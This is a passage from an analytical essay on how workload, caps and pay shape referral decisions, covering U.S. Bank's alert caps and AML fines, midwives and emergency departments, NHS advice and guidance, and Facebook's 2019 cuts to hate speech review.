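FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million, the OCC imposed $75 million, and the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to the Justice Department. These sums overlap because FinCEN counted payments to the Justice Department toward its penalty. Bethencourt, in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*, puts the total at more than $613 million. That total covers the unmonitored transfers and about 5,000 inaccurate reports on cash transactions as well as the caps. The director of FinCEN accused the bank of manipulating its software to cap alerts when it should have increased its capacity.

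In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. Penalties on individual executives matter because a cap saves money immediately, while a fine on the bank may come after the people who chose the cap have left.

### When banks report too much

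A regulator that punishes missing reports gives banks a reason to report too much. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this with a bank that monitors a transfer and receives a high or low signal of whether the transfer is money laundering. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

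Suppose 10% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 80% of the time. After a high signal, the probability of laundering is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

and after a low signal it is about 3%. If the bank reports only high signals, a report tells the government that laundering is about three times as likely as usual. If the bank reports everything, the probability after a report is still 10%, and the government has learned nothing.

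Which of these the bank does depends on the fine. Suppose a report costs the bank $100, and the government has a one in ten chance of uncovering laundering in a transfer that nobody reported. The bank saves money by reporting whenever

0.1 × probability of laundering × fine > $100

The bank reports transfers with high signals only if the fine is above $3,250, and those with low signals only if it is above $37,000. With a fine of $20,000, it therefore reports only the high-signal transfers, as the government wants. With a fine of $50,000, it reports every transfer.

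Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report. A $900 fee would bring the bank's cost per report to $1,000, raising the fine at which it starts reporting low signals from $37,000 to $370,000. The fee would also make the bank pay for diluting the information value of other reports. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then has more reason to investigate and is more likely to catch an unreported case. The same fine therefore gives the bank a stronger incentive to report.

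The American evidence in the paper fits the model. After the Patriot Act of 2001, fines rose and banks filed more reports. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. But prosecutions can fall for other reasons, such as investigators moving to terrorism cases. The published version, Takáts (2011), keeps the conclusion that more reports can mean less information.

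Pressure to report doesn't always produce low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, studied Italian banks before and after on-site inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some form of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The kind of pressure may matter more than the amount, because inspectors can look at how a bank monitors its accounts as well as at what it failed to file, whereas a fine for a missed report addresses only the failure to file.

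The model also leaves out most of what a SAR contains. A real report has names, amounts and a description, so investigators can search thousands of reports together, and one too weak to justify an investigation by itself may become useful once others mention the same account. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a recent example in which FinCEN linked 33,904 reports from September 2023 to December 2025 to about $12.7 billion of suspected investment scams.

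Defensive reporting also makes the U.S. Bank figures harder to interpret. A SAR records a suspicion, and investigators who fear a penalty will file when in doubt. The bank filed its late reports while under an official order to correct its failures, so some of them may be defensive. Defensive reporting is less likely to explain the 50% found in the bank's own tests, because the bank had good reason to want a low figure.

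A bank can also make both mistakes at once, by capping the alerts that investigators see and then filing a SAR on every doubtful case among them. The government would receive plenty of reports, but it couldn't tell from their number that some accounts had never been examined.

### Proposed changes to the American rules

US policy is now moving towards fewer reports and more tolerance of misses. A rule that FinCEN (2026) proposed in April would let banks concentrate their resources on higher-risk areas. According to the full text (FinCEN, 2026), commenters on an earlier plan found it hard to set priorities when they didn't know what examiners expected. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the proposal as saying that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper program, regulators would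 generally reserve major action for "significant or systemic failures".

The proposal doesn't change what banks must report. K2 Integrity, a consulting firm, lists changes to the SAR and cash report requirements among the reforms the proposal leaves for later. In September 2026, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report, and that these might depend partly on how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). FinCEN's plan was still a proposal in late October, and *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported a debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

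These changes would reduce the workload through rules based on the transaction or the customer, such as a minimum dollar amount or a rule about long-standing customers, whereas U.S. Bank's caps were based on the number of investigators. Such rules can still be bad, since criminals can get under a minimum by splitting large sums into small ones, but outsiders can read the rules and object to them. The government also varies its thresholds by risk. In parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border, an order that FinCEN renewed in September 2026 requires money-transfer businesses to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, rather than only those above the usual $10,000.

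The proposed tolerance for misses probably wouldn't have protected U.S. Bank, because alert caps that lasted five years and affected its main monitoring system look like a systemic failure. Firms also still have a motive for defensive reporting, because large penalties continue. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest penalty yet for a broker-dealer.

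### How far the case applies to value questions

A cap would work the same way on the discussion site, where the decisions are more like the bank's than they first appear. Whether a transaction is "suspicious" is partly a judgement, even though whether the money came from crime is a question of fact. Takáts notes that lawmakers left the word vague on purpose, so that criminals couldn't rely on simple rules. Two careful investigators may disagree about whether a customer's explanation is reasonable.

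They would still be applying a standard that the law had already set, so U.S. Bank could rerun its monitoring over old transactions and count the SARs it should have filed. To do the same, the site would need several informed people to judge each old appeal. A 50% result in the bank's tests meant that half of the transactions needed a report, whereas if the judges split evenly on every appeal in a sample, all of those appeals might need a referral.

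An outside authority, the OCC, could also make U.S. Bank review its past activity and pay a penalty. The discussion site has no equivalent unless a regulator or the site itself creates one. Fining the site for every contested appeal that the AI system decided alone would bring back the problem Takáts describes. The site would have a reason to refer all 10,000 appeals a week, and the trigger would not help reviewers choose the 400 they have time for.

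## Midwives, emergency doctors and family doctors: referral under workload and payment

At U.S. Bank, the investigators who received the alerts were short of time, so the bank cut the number of alerts. In a hospital, the person deciding whether to refer is often the one short of time. A midwife with two women in labour, for example, can reduce her workload by calling a doctor. Health services have also spent decades paying gatekeepers to refer less, or to ask a specialist before they refer.

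### Busy midwives

*Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) analyses 16,355 births in the delivery unit of a large British teaching hospital from April 2008 to March 2013. The sample excludes planned caesareans, very high-risk births and births to women who came to the unit because they already needed a specialist. A midwife looks after each woman and delivers the baby if all goes well. Otherwise, she refers the woman to a doctor, who uses forceps or a vacuum pump or performs an emergency caesarean. Midwives earn a fixed salary, so referring a woman doesn't affect their pay.

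The study measured workload as the number of other patients per midwife, averaged over the three hours before each birth. It excluded the woman herself because a difficult labour lasts longer, so counting her would raise the workload figure used to explain what happened to her. The average was 1.11. To show the size of the effects, the study compares a quiet unit, with 0.39 other patients per midwife, and a busy one, with 1.90, which are two standard deviations below and above the average.

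Unplanned births arrive almost at random, so how busy a shift is depends largely on chance. The researchers also adjusted for many facts about the mother, the pregnancy and the time, in case busy hours brought harder cases. They then separately analysed women whose labour began by itself and women whose labour the hospital had induced with drugs before they reached the unit. Induced labours are more complex, and a midwife can tell from the start which kind she is dealing with.

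Epidurals, injections in the lower back that numb the pain of labour, also complicated the analysis. They make it more likely that a woman will need a doctor, but a midwife who already expects to call a doctor may arrange an epidural first. To separate these two explanations, the researchers used factors that affect whether a woman gets an epidural but not whether she then needs a doctor. One was how busy the operating theatres had been two to four hours before the birth, since theatres and epidurals need the same anaesthetists. Another, for women who came from home, was how far they had to travel, because those from further away tend to arrive too late for an epidural.

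| | Quiet unit | Busy unit |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural, labour began by itself | 32.0% | 22.8% |
| Doctor-led delivery, labour began by itself | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Doctor-led delivery, induced labour | 37.1% | 42.3% |

When the unit was busy, women whose labour began on its own got fewer epidurals. An epidural raises the chance of a doctor-led delivery by about 19 percentage points, so these women needed doctors less often. Workload had no further effect on their referrals. Induced women got epidurals about as often as before, but midwives referred more of them to doctors. The increase was 5.2 percentage points, close to the 6.7 points that the study associates with diabetes in the mother.

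Fewer epidurals and more referrals both save the midwife time. After an epidural she has to stay with the woman for at least 30 minutes. After a referral the doctor takes over the responsibility and much of the work. A forceps or vacuum delivery takes a doctor about 45 minutes, and an emergency caesarean about an hour and a half. Doctors may turn away a straightforward case, which would explain why the extra referrals were all among the complex ones. Freeman and colleagues estimate that the extra referrals cost the hospital about £61 per induced patient, while the missing epidurals saved it about £200 on each of the other patients.

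The overall referral rate, weighted by the size of the two groups, works out at 38.6% in a quiet unit and 38.3% in a busy one. A manager who watched only that rate would conclude that midwives refer the same way however busy they are.

Freeman and colleagues think it unlikely that care got worse in busy units and more women needed a doctor, because the babies' health scores did not fall. However, severe tears became more common at high workload, so their data don't quite rule this out. Busier doctors can't explain the rise in referrals either, since a busy doctor would accept fewer. That opposite effect appears in the same data, where an induced woman was about 10 percentage points less likely to have a doctor-led delivery if the operating theatre was in use when she gave birth. A shortage of midwives therefore raised referrals, while a shortage of theatre space lowered them, as the shortage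 of investigators did at U.S. Bank.

The epidurals also show how a loss to patients can look like an improvement in a hospital's data. Women who went without one because the unit was busy left hospital sooner and their care cost less, and the study suggests that quiet units may overtreat. But the data cover costs, lengths of stay and complications, but not the women's pain. Whether fewer epidurals are an improvement depends mostly on how much that pain matters.

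### A crowded emergency department

In an emergency department, the referral decision is whether to admit a patient to a ward or send them home. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020), in *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, counted both kinds of error in 377,346 adult visits to one large British hospital. They called a discharge wrongful if the patient returned within seven days with the same kind of complaint and was then admitted. They called an admission unnecessary if the patient left the ward within 24 hours without any treatment or procedure. By these definitions, 0.71% of visits ended in a wrongful discharge and 4.34% in an unnecessary admission.

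Both measures are rough. A patient with chest pain may need a night under observation even if nothing turns up, and one who goes to a different hospital after being wrongly discharged doesn't appear in the count. Still, few studies of gatekeepers include any count of misses.

The department had a government target for 95% of patients to leave within four hours. Each breach could cost £200, or about £75,000 in a month when 5% of patients overstayed and about £300,000 when 20% did. In a crowded department, patients wait longer to see a doctor, who then has less of the four hours left to decide whether to admit them. Doctors tend to admit when in doubt, and one told the researchers that "no one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to the hospital."

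The researchers estimated that, if doctors had to make every decision in the main department, going from a very quiet department to a very crowded one would raise unnecessary admissions by 27.1% and lower wrongful discharges by 17.2%. The quota on the discussion site had the opposite effect, increasing misses and making the referred cases look better. Because unnecessary admissions are much more common than wrongful discharges, crowding would add roughly seven or eight of them for each wrongful discharge it prevented. That may or may not be a good trade-off, since an unnecessary stay can expose a frail patient to infections and falls, and it takes a bed from somebody else. But the ratio results from crowding and a time limit rather than from anybody's judgement of the harms.

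Family doctors respond similarly when they lack time. In *Primary Care Physicians' Experiences With and Adaptations to Time Constraints*, almost all the American doctors studied admitted ordering tests or referrals they wouldn't have wanted if they'd had time for a thorough evaluation.

In a second stage, the hospital's doctors could send an uncertain case to a small unit next door, with eight beds and six seats, where the patient could stay for up to a day while staff ran more tests. A senior emergency doctor then made the decision. About 10% of patients went through this unit.

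| | With the unit | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary admissions, all patients | 4.34% | 4.96% |
| Wrongful discharges, all patients | 0.71% | 0.92% |
| Unnecessary admissions, patients sent to the unit | 5.06% | 11.06% |
| Wrongful discharges, patients sent to the unit | 1.05% | 3.10% |

Both kinds of error fell. Just making doctors stricter or more lenient about admission reduces one kind but increases the other, whereas more information and a more experienced doctor can reduce both. The unit still did better after the researchers adjusted for the extra time patients spent in it, so the doctors' seniority and a habit of sending people home probably contributed too.

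The unit would have lost more than half of its effect if patients had been sent to it at random instead of being chosen by doctors. Among the quarter of patients most at risk of an unnecessary admission, an estimated 14.0% would be admitted unnecessarily without the unit, and 4.8% if all of them went through it. Low-risk patients did no better there than in the main department. Staffing the unit made the main department more crowded, but Freeman and colleagues estimate that the hospital still made fewer errors than it would have with everyone in one large department. They think that sending the riskiest 25% of patients through the unit could cut unnecessary admissions by up to a third, though that is well beyond the 10% of patients that the hospital sent.

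The four-hour target also affected the second stage, because a transfer to the unit stopped the clock. Two thirds of transfers came in the last half hour before the limit. This was partly because a doctor has to examine a patient before finding the case uncertain, but the senior doctor in charge also sometimes used the unit to free up space. Each transfer needed a senior doctor's agreement and took a nurse about 45 minutes of paperwork, which limited this practice.

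On the discussion site, the equivalent would be a senior reviewer with a day to spend on the few appeals that a first reviewer couldn't decide. That would help most when the first reviewer lacked context, just as an extra day of tests can reveal whether a patient is having a heart attack. When people disagree about a slur, more reading won't make them agree, so a second stage is useful only if the senior reviewer has the authority to decide the appeal or can take it to those who do.

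### Why a bonus for fewer referrals can fail

The midwives and emergency doctors had no financial reason to refer more or less, but many gatekeepers have one. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, analyse a firm whose gatekeeper diagnoses each customer's problem and either tries to solve it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper is to solve it. The firm can use the costs of the gatekeeper and the specialist to work out the referral rate it wants. But only the gatekeeper knows how complex each problem is and how good he or she is at solving it, so the firm can't check individual decisions and has to influence them through pay.

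A bonus for a low referral rate seems the obvious way to do this. Shumsky and Pinker find that such a bonus doesn't always lead to the best decisions, and that the firm may also have to pay for the number of customers seen. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose easy, middling and hard problems are equally common, and the gatekeeper can solve 95%, 60% and 35% of them. A diagnosis takes ten minutes and an attempt at a solution takes ten more, at a cost to the firm of £1 a minute. A specialist costs £60. If an attempt fails, the customer goes to the specialist anyway, and the failure costs a further £40. After the diagnosis, an attempt that succeeds with probability s therefore costs the firm

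£10 + (1 − s) × £100

on average, compared with £60 for an immediate referral. That comes to £15 for an easy problem, £50 for a middling one and £75 for a hard one, so the firm wants the gatekeeper to refer the hard problems at once.

Suppose the firm pays the gatekeeper £10 for each customer who never reaches a specialist, much as some customer-service software is priced per resolved conversation. Given three customers, one of each kind, a gatekeeper who attempts the easy and middling problems solves 1.55 of them on average in 50 minutes and earns 31p a minute. One who attempts all three solves 1.90 in an hour and earns 31.7p a minute. A gatekeeper who wants to earn as much as possible per hour will therefore attempt the hard problems too, and about two thirds of those attempts will fail.

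Changing the size of the bonus makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both figures. The firm can fix this by also paying the gatekeeper £1 for every customer seen, which gives the gatekeeper a reason to move on to the next one. Attempting only the easy and middling problems then earns 37p a minute, slightly more than the 36.7p from attempting all three kinds. The referral rate, including failed attempts that end with the specialist, rises from 37% to 48%. A firm that judged the change by its referral rate would think it had made things worse, although it now saves £15 on every hard problem.

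Gatekeepers also differ in skill, and a less skilled one should refer more. Shumsky and Pinker show that a firm with two kinds of gatekeeper can still get the best result, either by offering two contracts and letting each gatekeeper choose, or by finding one contract that works for both. A single referral-rate target would be too strict for one kind or too lax for the other.

The example assumes that another customer is always waiting and the gatekeeper cares only about money. Neither has to be true of a doctor. People may also respond to incentives more strongly than the model predicts, as participants did in the experiments in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021). Participants worked through a series of requests. When a first attempt failed, they could spend more time on a second or transfer the request to an expert. Some earned a bonus for each request they solved,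 while others also paid a charge for each transfer.

Participants with only the bonus made mistakes, but on average they didn't transfer too often or too rarely. Those who also faced the charge transferred less often than would have earned them the most money. The researchers had allowed for the difference in what was at stake, so these participants seem to have overreacted to the charge itself. An employer who sets the charge at the right level could therefore still get too few referrals. Participants also transferred more often when someone was waiting, as the midwives did with complex cases, and the increase was about as large as it should have been.

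### Doctors who pay for their patients' treatment

From 1991 to 1999, English family doctors could become fundholders, who received a budget and paid for many specialist services out of it. A referral therefore cost the practice money. American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which insure patients and can also control their access to specialists, are in much the same position. Malcomson (2003), in *Health Service Gatekeepers*, explains why a gatekeeper who pays for treatment tends to refer too few patients.

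Suppose a treatment is worth £1,000 to a patient. It has a two in three chance of costing £600 and a one in three chance of costing £1,200, so it costs £800 on average and the patient should have it. The doctor could find out the true cost with tests that take £80 worth of time. If the treatment would cost £1,200, withholding it saves £200 more than the patient loses. That happens a third of the time, so the tests are worth about £67 on average, which is less than they cost. But a doctor who pays for the treatment saves the whole £1,200 by not referring, or £400 on average, and will run the tests anyway. A third of these patients will then go without treatment.

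The doctor's incentive is too strong because the doctor pays for the treatment but the patient benefits. Malcomson also finds that when doctors see the symptoms before choosing whether to investigate, patients seeking a referral never prefer a doctor with this incentive to one without it. Patients in the model can ask for a second opinion, so a doctor must show that the cost exceeds the benefit to refuse a referral. A doctor who could refuse without giving a reason would have even more scope to save money.

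American doctors reported this kind of pressure when managed care spread in the 1990s. In *Primary care physicians' experience of financial incentives in managed-care systems*, Grumbach, Osmond and colleagues (1998) analysed answers from 766 doctors in urban California. Of these, 57% felt pressure from the managed-care organisation to limit referrals, and 17% believed this pressure compromised care. Doctors whose pay included an incentive based on referrals had about 2.5 times the odds of reporting pressure that compromised care, though the margin of error was wide (1.2 to 5.0).

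Even more of the doctors, 75%, felt pressure to see more patients per day, and 24% thought that this compromised care. Some employers may therefore have used both of the payments in Shumsky and Pinker's model, one for volume and one for few referrals, without balancing them correctly. The pressures can also conflict, because a bonus for few referrals gives a doctor a reason to keep patients whom a ten-minute limit on appointments gives them a reason to refer.

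In a 1999 survey of 619 generalist doctors in Minnesota, Keating, Landon and Ayanian (2004) found that 26% reported pressure to limit referrals. This pressure was more common among doctors with direct income from capitation, a fixed payment for each patient however much care they need. Both surveys measure what doctors felt, which doesn't establish whether patients were harmed, since doctors may resent harmless limits or get used to harmful ones.

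### Paying English doctors to ask first

English policy now encourages family doctors more strongly to ask a specialist before referring a patient. Under a scheme called advice and guidance, they can consult a hospital specialist without the specialist seeing the patient. NHS England's *Advice and guidance enhanced service 2025/26* (2025) did not require doctors to do this before every referral, though practices had to follow any local rules that did. According to Pulse's *Contract details new enhanced service to fund advice and guidance (A&G)*, the scheme had £80 million in funding and paid £20 for each request, a fee that covered any follow-up questions.

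A practice received the £20 whatever the specialist answered, so it earned nothing extra by not referring a patient who needed hospital care. That makes the payment a safer incentive than fundholding or a bonus for fewer referrals. But it also paid for questions doctors didn't need to ask, which take up specialists' time.

Under the 2026/27 terms, practices must use advice and guidance before a planned referral, or instead of one, "where clinically appropriate", according to an NHS England letter quoted by Pulse. They no longer receive a separate payment for doing so. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners*, £82 million from the old scheme became part of practices' core funding. *GP contract changes England 2026/27*, from the BMA, the doctors' trade union, includes this money in a total increase of £485 million. A practice now gets the same amount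 however many requests it sends, so each request adds work without adding pay. Where a doctor has to make a request before referring, the referral also takes more effort. If doctors react to that effort as Hathaway and colleagues' participants did to a charge, they may refer less than the added effort justifies.

In the same answer, the government denied having a target for advice and guidance and promised that patients who need a hospital referral will get one. But its Neighbourhood Health Framework mentions a "diversion rate" of 25%, which the government said was based on areas where the model already works well. A local health board that falls short of 25% may well treat the figure as a target. It would then have a reason to count it as a failure whenever a specialist agrees to see a patient.

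The scheme resembles the slow stage in the emergency department, since a more expert person looks at an uncertain case before the gatekeeper decides. One drawback is that the specialist giving advice has only the family doctor's account, whereas the specialist in the emergency unit could examine the patient. Another is that a request for advice, like a transfer to the unit, can leave part of the patient's wait uncounted. The health service measures how long patients wait between referral and treatment, and under the 2025/26 terms a request for advice did not start that count. Advice can settle a question quickly and spare the patient a hospital visit, but when it only delays a referral, the measured waiting time doesn't include the delay.

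### Whether necessary referrals fell too

In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026), the health minister Stephen Kinnock credited advice and guidance with 1.3 million avoided cases between April and December 2025. The count would be the same even if a tenth of those patients had needed to see a specialist.

The surveys of American doctors and the English payment terms don't separate necessary referrals from unnecessary ones either. Jiwa (2010), in *Referral from primary to secondary care*, wrote that nobody knew how much patients suffered when a gatekeeper denied them a specialist. Some may miss timely help, while others may avoid harm from unnecessary tests. The King's Fund (2010), a health think tank, reviewed more than 350 articles on diagnosis and referral and found no comprehensive national data for judging the quality of English practice.

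The emergency department study comes closest to an answer because it counted wrongful discharges as well as unnecessary admissions, but it measured the effect of crowding, not payment. To measure a payment scheme's effect, a health service would have to follow up patients whom doctors did not refer and have specialists judge how many should have been referred. U.S. Bank did something similar with the alerts just below its limits. Without such a follow-up, the reported saving can be the same whether a scheme removes only wasteful referrals or a tenth of all referrals at random.

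### When doctors differ too much

Letting doctors refer as they like isn't clearly better for patients. Studies of family doctors in the British health service have found that referral rates vary between twofold and twentyfold, and The King's Fund also found significant variation in practice and room for improvement. If two doctors have similar patients and one refers three times as many as the other, at least one of them is probably making a lot of mistakes. An unnecessary referral also takes an appointment from someone who needs it more. Referrals are common, too. *Dropping the Baton* (Mehrotra, Forrest and Lin, 2011) reports that more than a third of American patients are referred to a specialist each year.

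Economic theory doesn't rule out paying doctors to refer less. In *Diagnostics and Treatment*, Kifmann and Griebenow study family doctors and specialists who each have private information from their own diagnoses. They find that the best contract can include paying the family doctor extra to treat a patient without a referral.

Some of the variation is chance, though. If every doctor had a 5% chance of referring any patient, 200 consultations would produce ten referrals on average. About one doctor in twenty would fall outside the range from 4 to 16, so a fourfold difference can arise between doctors who behave identically. With 2,000 consultations each, the equivalent range is 81 to 119, which is only about a 1.5-fold difference. A health service should therefore collect plenty of data before it calls a doctor an outlier, and then check whether that doctor has older or sicker patients.

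Even real variation in referral rates doesn't show who is wrong. The doctor who refers least may be skilled or may be missing cancers. Pressure on everyone to refer less pushes that doctor to refer even less, and it may have little effect on the doctors who refer most. Something similar happened at the American bank whose call centre inspired Hathaway and colleagues' experiments. Agents' transfer rates for the same type of request, problems with access to online banking, ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. In April 2018 the bank introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts, to encourage quick transfers of long problems and discourage transfers of short ones.

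Over the next six months the median transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%. Rates fell substantially across most of the range but not above the 85th percentile, where a manager worried about excessive transfers would most want a change. The comparison isn't conclusive because the bank had no control group and some agents changed between the two periods. It also doesn't show whether the customers whom agents stopped transferring got their problems solved.

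Examining individual outliers is a more careful way to apply pressure than setting a general target. According to the NHS England letter in Pulse, the 2026/27 contract requires English practices with "unwarranted variation" in performance to work with their local health board. That term isn't limited to referrals, but a board could use it to examine a sample of cases from doctors who refer unusually few patients as well as those who refer unusually many.

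Software might seem to avoid these problems, since it has no shift to get through and no bonus to earn. The working paper *Algorithmic Gatekeeping* compares the two kinds of gatekeeper. A human notices things about a customer that never reach the software's data. But because the firm can't verify them either, it can't stop the human from using that freedom to refer too much or too little. Software loses the information along with the bias. When there is little such information to lose, software does better if

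|a| > √v

where a is how far the human's incentives shift the decision and v is the variance of the part of a case's complexity that only the human can see. On a scale of 0 to 100, suppose those private cues typically change the estimate of complexity by 5 points, and a bonus makes the human wait until a case is 8 points harder than it should be before referring it. The firm would then do better with software. If software only screens cases before a human decides, it reduces missed referrals but not unnecessary ones.

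This comparison assumes that the firm wants the right cases referred. Fundholders and HMOs saved money on every patient they did not refer, and U.S. Bank saved investigators' wages on every alert it suppressed. If the firm that sets the software's threshold has the same reason to refer too little, replacing the human gatekeeper loses the gatekeeper's private information without removing the bias against referral.

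## Facebook: cutting the cost of human review of hate speech

Facebook had a similar reason to refer too few posts, because it paid for every review and decided which posts reached a reviewer. Posts reach reviewers when users report them or software selects them. On 6 August 2019 an employee wrote an internal note, "Cost control: a hate speech exploration", about how to spend less on reviewing both kinds of post. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the note and thousands of other pages to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and a group of news organisations obtained those copies in 2021.

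### What the reviews cost

Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* quotes the note's description of hate speech as "clearly the most expensive problem" in moderation. Reviewers had to know the local language, so Facebook needed staff for queues all over the world, even though hate speech didn't have the most posts to review. Aryan, Mukul and Singh's *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* puts the spending at over $2 million a week, or more than $104 million a year. The August note gave only percentages, so the dollar figure seems to come from a plan for the first half of 2019, which aimed to cut the cost of hate speech review by 15%.

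According to the note, 74.9% of the money went on "reactive" work, reviewing content that users or others had flagged. The other 25.1% went on posts that Facebook had found itself. Reviewers took action on "at best 25%" of the content that came from reports. If every review cost about the same, Facebook was spending roughly $1 million a week on reports that ended with the post staying up.

The author took the cut as given, writing that "the cost reductions are coming no matter what we do", and expected the hate speech team to bear much of it. The cut was partly meant to pay for new initiatives. The open question was how far Facebook could cut before it lost the ability to review reports and look for hate speech at all. The choice of which posts still needed human review therefore had to fit the budget.

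### Three ways to review less

The author proposed reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts detected by software, and fewer appeals.

User reports offered the largest saving. One method was to ignore "benign" reports, but a person or program has to judge a report benign before a reviewer has read it. Platformer's *The tier list* describes a May 2019 note that had already announced similar measures. Facebook would add hurdles to reporting hate speech and automatically close a report if few people had seen the post or the issue wasn't severe.

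Limiting review by number of views drops both contested and straightforward cases. Severity is a worse filter for value questions, because people mostly agree about the severe cases. Nearly everyone would delete a call to kill members of a minority, but people may disagree about something milder, such as a joke about the same minority. People outside the targeted group may also see a coded insult as harmless, and a model trained on their decisions may classify it the same way.

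Facebook's software flagged many posts as possible hate speech with too little confidence to delete them. Facebook could send such a post to a reviewer or show it to fewer people. With less review, more of these posts would stay up, some with a smaller audience. They probably include sarcasm and quoted slurs, which people can disagree about and software can misclassify. If Facebook shows a post to fewer people instead of sending it to a reviewer, no person decides whether to allow or ban it.

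For appeals, the author suggested adding "friction" and asking users to "be more thoughtful before submitting a request for re-review". Appeals accounted for only about a tenth of the spending, so even abolishing them would have saved little. Every appeal shows that at least one person disputes the decision. That person usually wrote the post and is hardly neutral, and many appeals are hopeless, but friction also discourages people with good grounds who are short of time or doubt that anyone will listen. It also deprives engineers of some of the reversed decisions that could help them learn where the system goes wrong.

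Cutting reports does the most damage in languages the software can't classify. An internal study of anti-Muslim content in India, quoted by Platformer, found that much of it went unflagged because Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers. Facebook had no hate speech classifier in Ethiopia, so a post there could hardly reach a reviewer unless a user reported it. English, for which the software was better, accounted for 37.69% of the spending on hate speech, and the August note also proposed doing that work more cheaply. Using cheaper reviewers would save money without dropping any cases, provided they were as good as the existing ones.

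Facebook did begin to close some reports without human review, and in March 2020, when it was short of moderators, it warned users that this would happen. According to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023), it was still sending that message three years later for reports that its software rated lower risk, and still blaming a high volume of reports. Facebook was at least candid in telling users that nobody had looked at their reports. A notice that the post broke no rules would have implied that it had reached a decision.

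### Whether a report without action wastes a review

According to the May note, reviewers found no violation in 75% of hate speech reports and could better spend the time looking for worse posts. There is a good case for moving them to posts selected by software. If they find violations in, say, half of those posts, compared with a quarter of reports, the move doubles the number of hateful posts they remove. Many people also report posts simply because they dislike them.

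But leaving a post up is a decision too, and a 25% action rate doesn't show how hard that decision was. Two invented batches of 100 reports can have the same rate:

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly hateful | 25 | 10 |
| Plainly harmless | 75 | 60 |
| Would split reviewers evenly | 0 | 30 |
| Reports that lead to action | 25 | 25 |
| Reports on which two reviewers would disagree | 0 | 15 |

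Good software could replace the reviewers in batch A. In batch B, reviewers remove half of the 30 contested posts, and which half depends on who reviews them. Suppose Facebook gave reviewers only 25 of every 100 reports because that is how many lead to action. Even with a perfect ranking by likelihood of a violation, they would read the 10 hateful posts and 15 of the contested ones, and nobody would read the other 15.

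A company can find out which batch it has by giving a sample of reports to two reviewers independently and counting how often they disagree. It can't find out from the action rate alone. A rate of 25% also isn't especially low for this kind of work. At U.S. Bank, only 9% of the look-back alerts led to a report, and the bank still had to review the alerts.

Judging review by its action rate also favours sending reviewers posts that almost certainly break the rules, because those posts produce the highest rate. Reviewing them is useful if the software isn't allowed to delete them by itself, but they are the posts on which a reviewer is least likely to disagree with the software.

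### How fewer complaints improved the software's score

In 2019 Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to the opening of an October 2021 Wall Street Journal report, which Fox Business reprinted in *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The changes made the company more dependent on AI and inflated the AI's apparent success in its public statistics.

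The statistic most open to this effect is the proactive rate, the share of removed posts that Facebook found before any user reported them. Suppose software finds 80 of the hateful posts removed in a day and user reports lead to the removal of the other 20, so the proactive rate is 80%. If new hurdles halve the removals that come from reports, the rate rises to 80/90, or 89%, even though the software finds no more posts than before and ten more hateful posts stay up.

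The published share of removed hate speech posts that Facebook's software found before users reported them rose from about 80% in the last quarter of 2019 to 89% in the first quarter of 2020, mostly because the software found more posts. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook removed about 10 million hate speech posts in the later quarter, and never more than 7 million in any quarter before. The software's own finds must therefore have grown by roughly 3 million. Removals that began with a user report could have fallen by at most 0.3 million, from 1.4 million to 1.1 million, which would explain less than half of the rise in the rate. The changes of 2019 may have had more effect on earlier quarters.

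The proactive rate can also be high when software misses almost all hate speech. In mid-2019 a senior Facebook engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021 another team estimated 3% to 5%. If software removes 39 of 1,000 hateful posts and a user report leads to the removal of one more, the proactive rate is 97.5%, even though 960 posts stay up.

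### Meta's replies

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, denied that the August note called for cuts to the budget for removing hate speech, and denied that the company had made any. A spokesperson told Aryan and colleagues that its teams had spent more hours on hate speech every year, and that the note only considered how to work more efficiently. The company had over 40,000 people working on safety and security, and had hired more people with expertise in particular languages and countries. It did not answer when asked how its annual spending on hate speech review had changed since 2019.

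The denial and the Journal's findings can both be true. Total hours spent "addressing hate speech" can rise while hours spent on user reports fall, if reviewers move to posts that software has selected. According to Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules*, Facebook also told the Journal that it had put the savings into better algorithms and had since removed "some" of the friction in reporting. By that account, Facebook moved money from reviewing complaints to building software without cutting the total.

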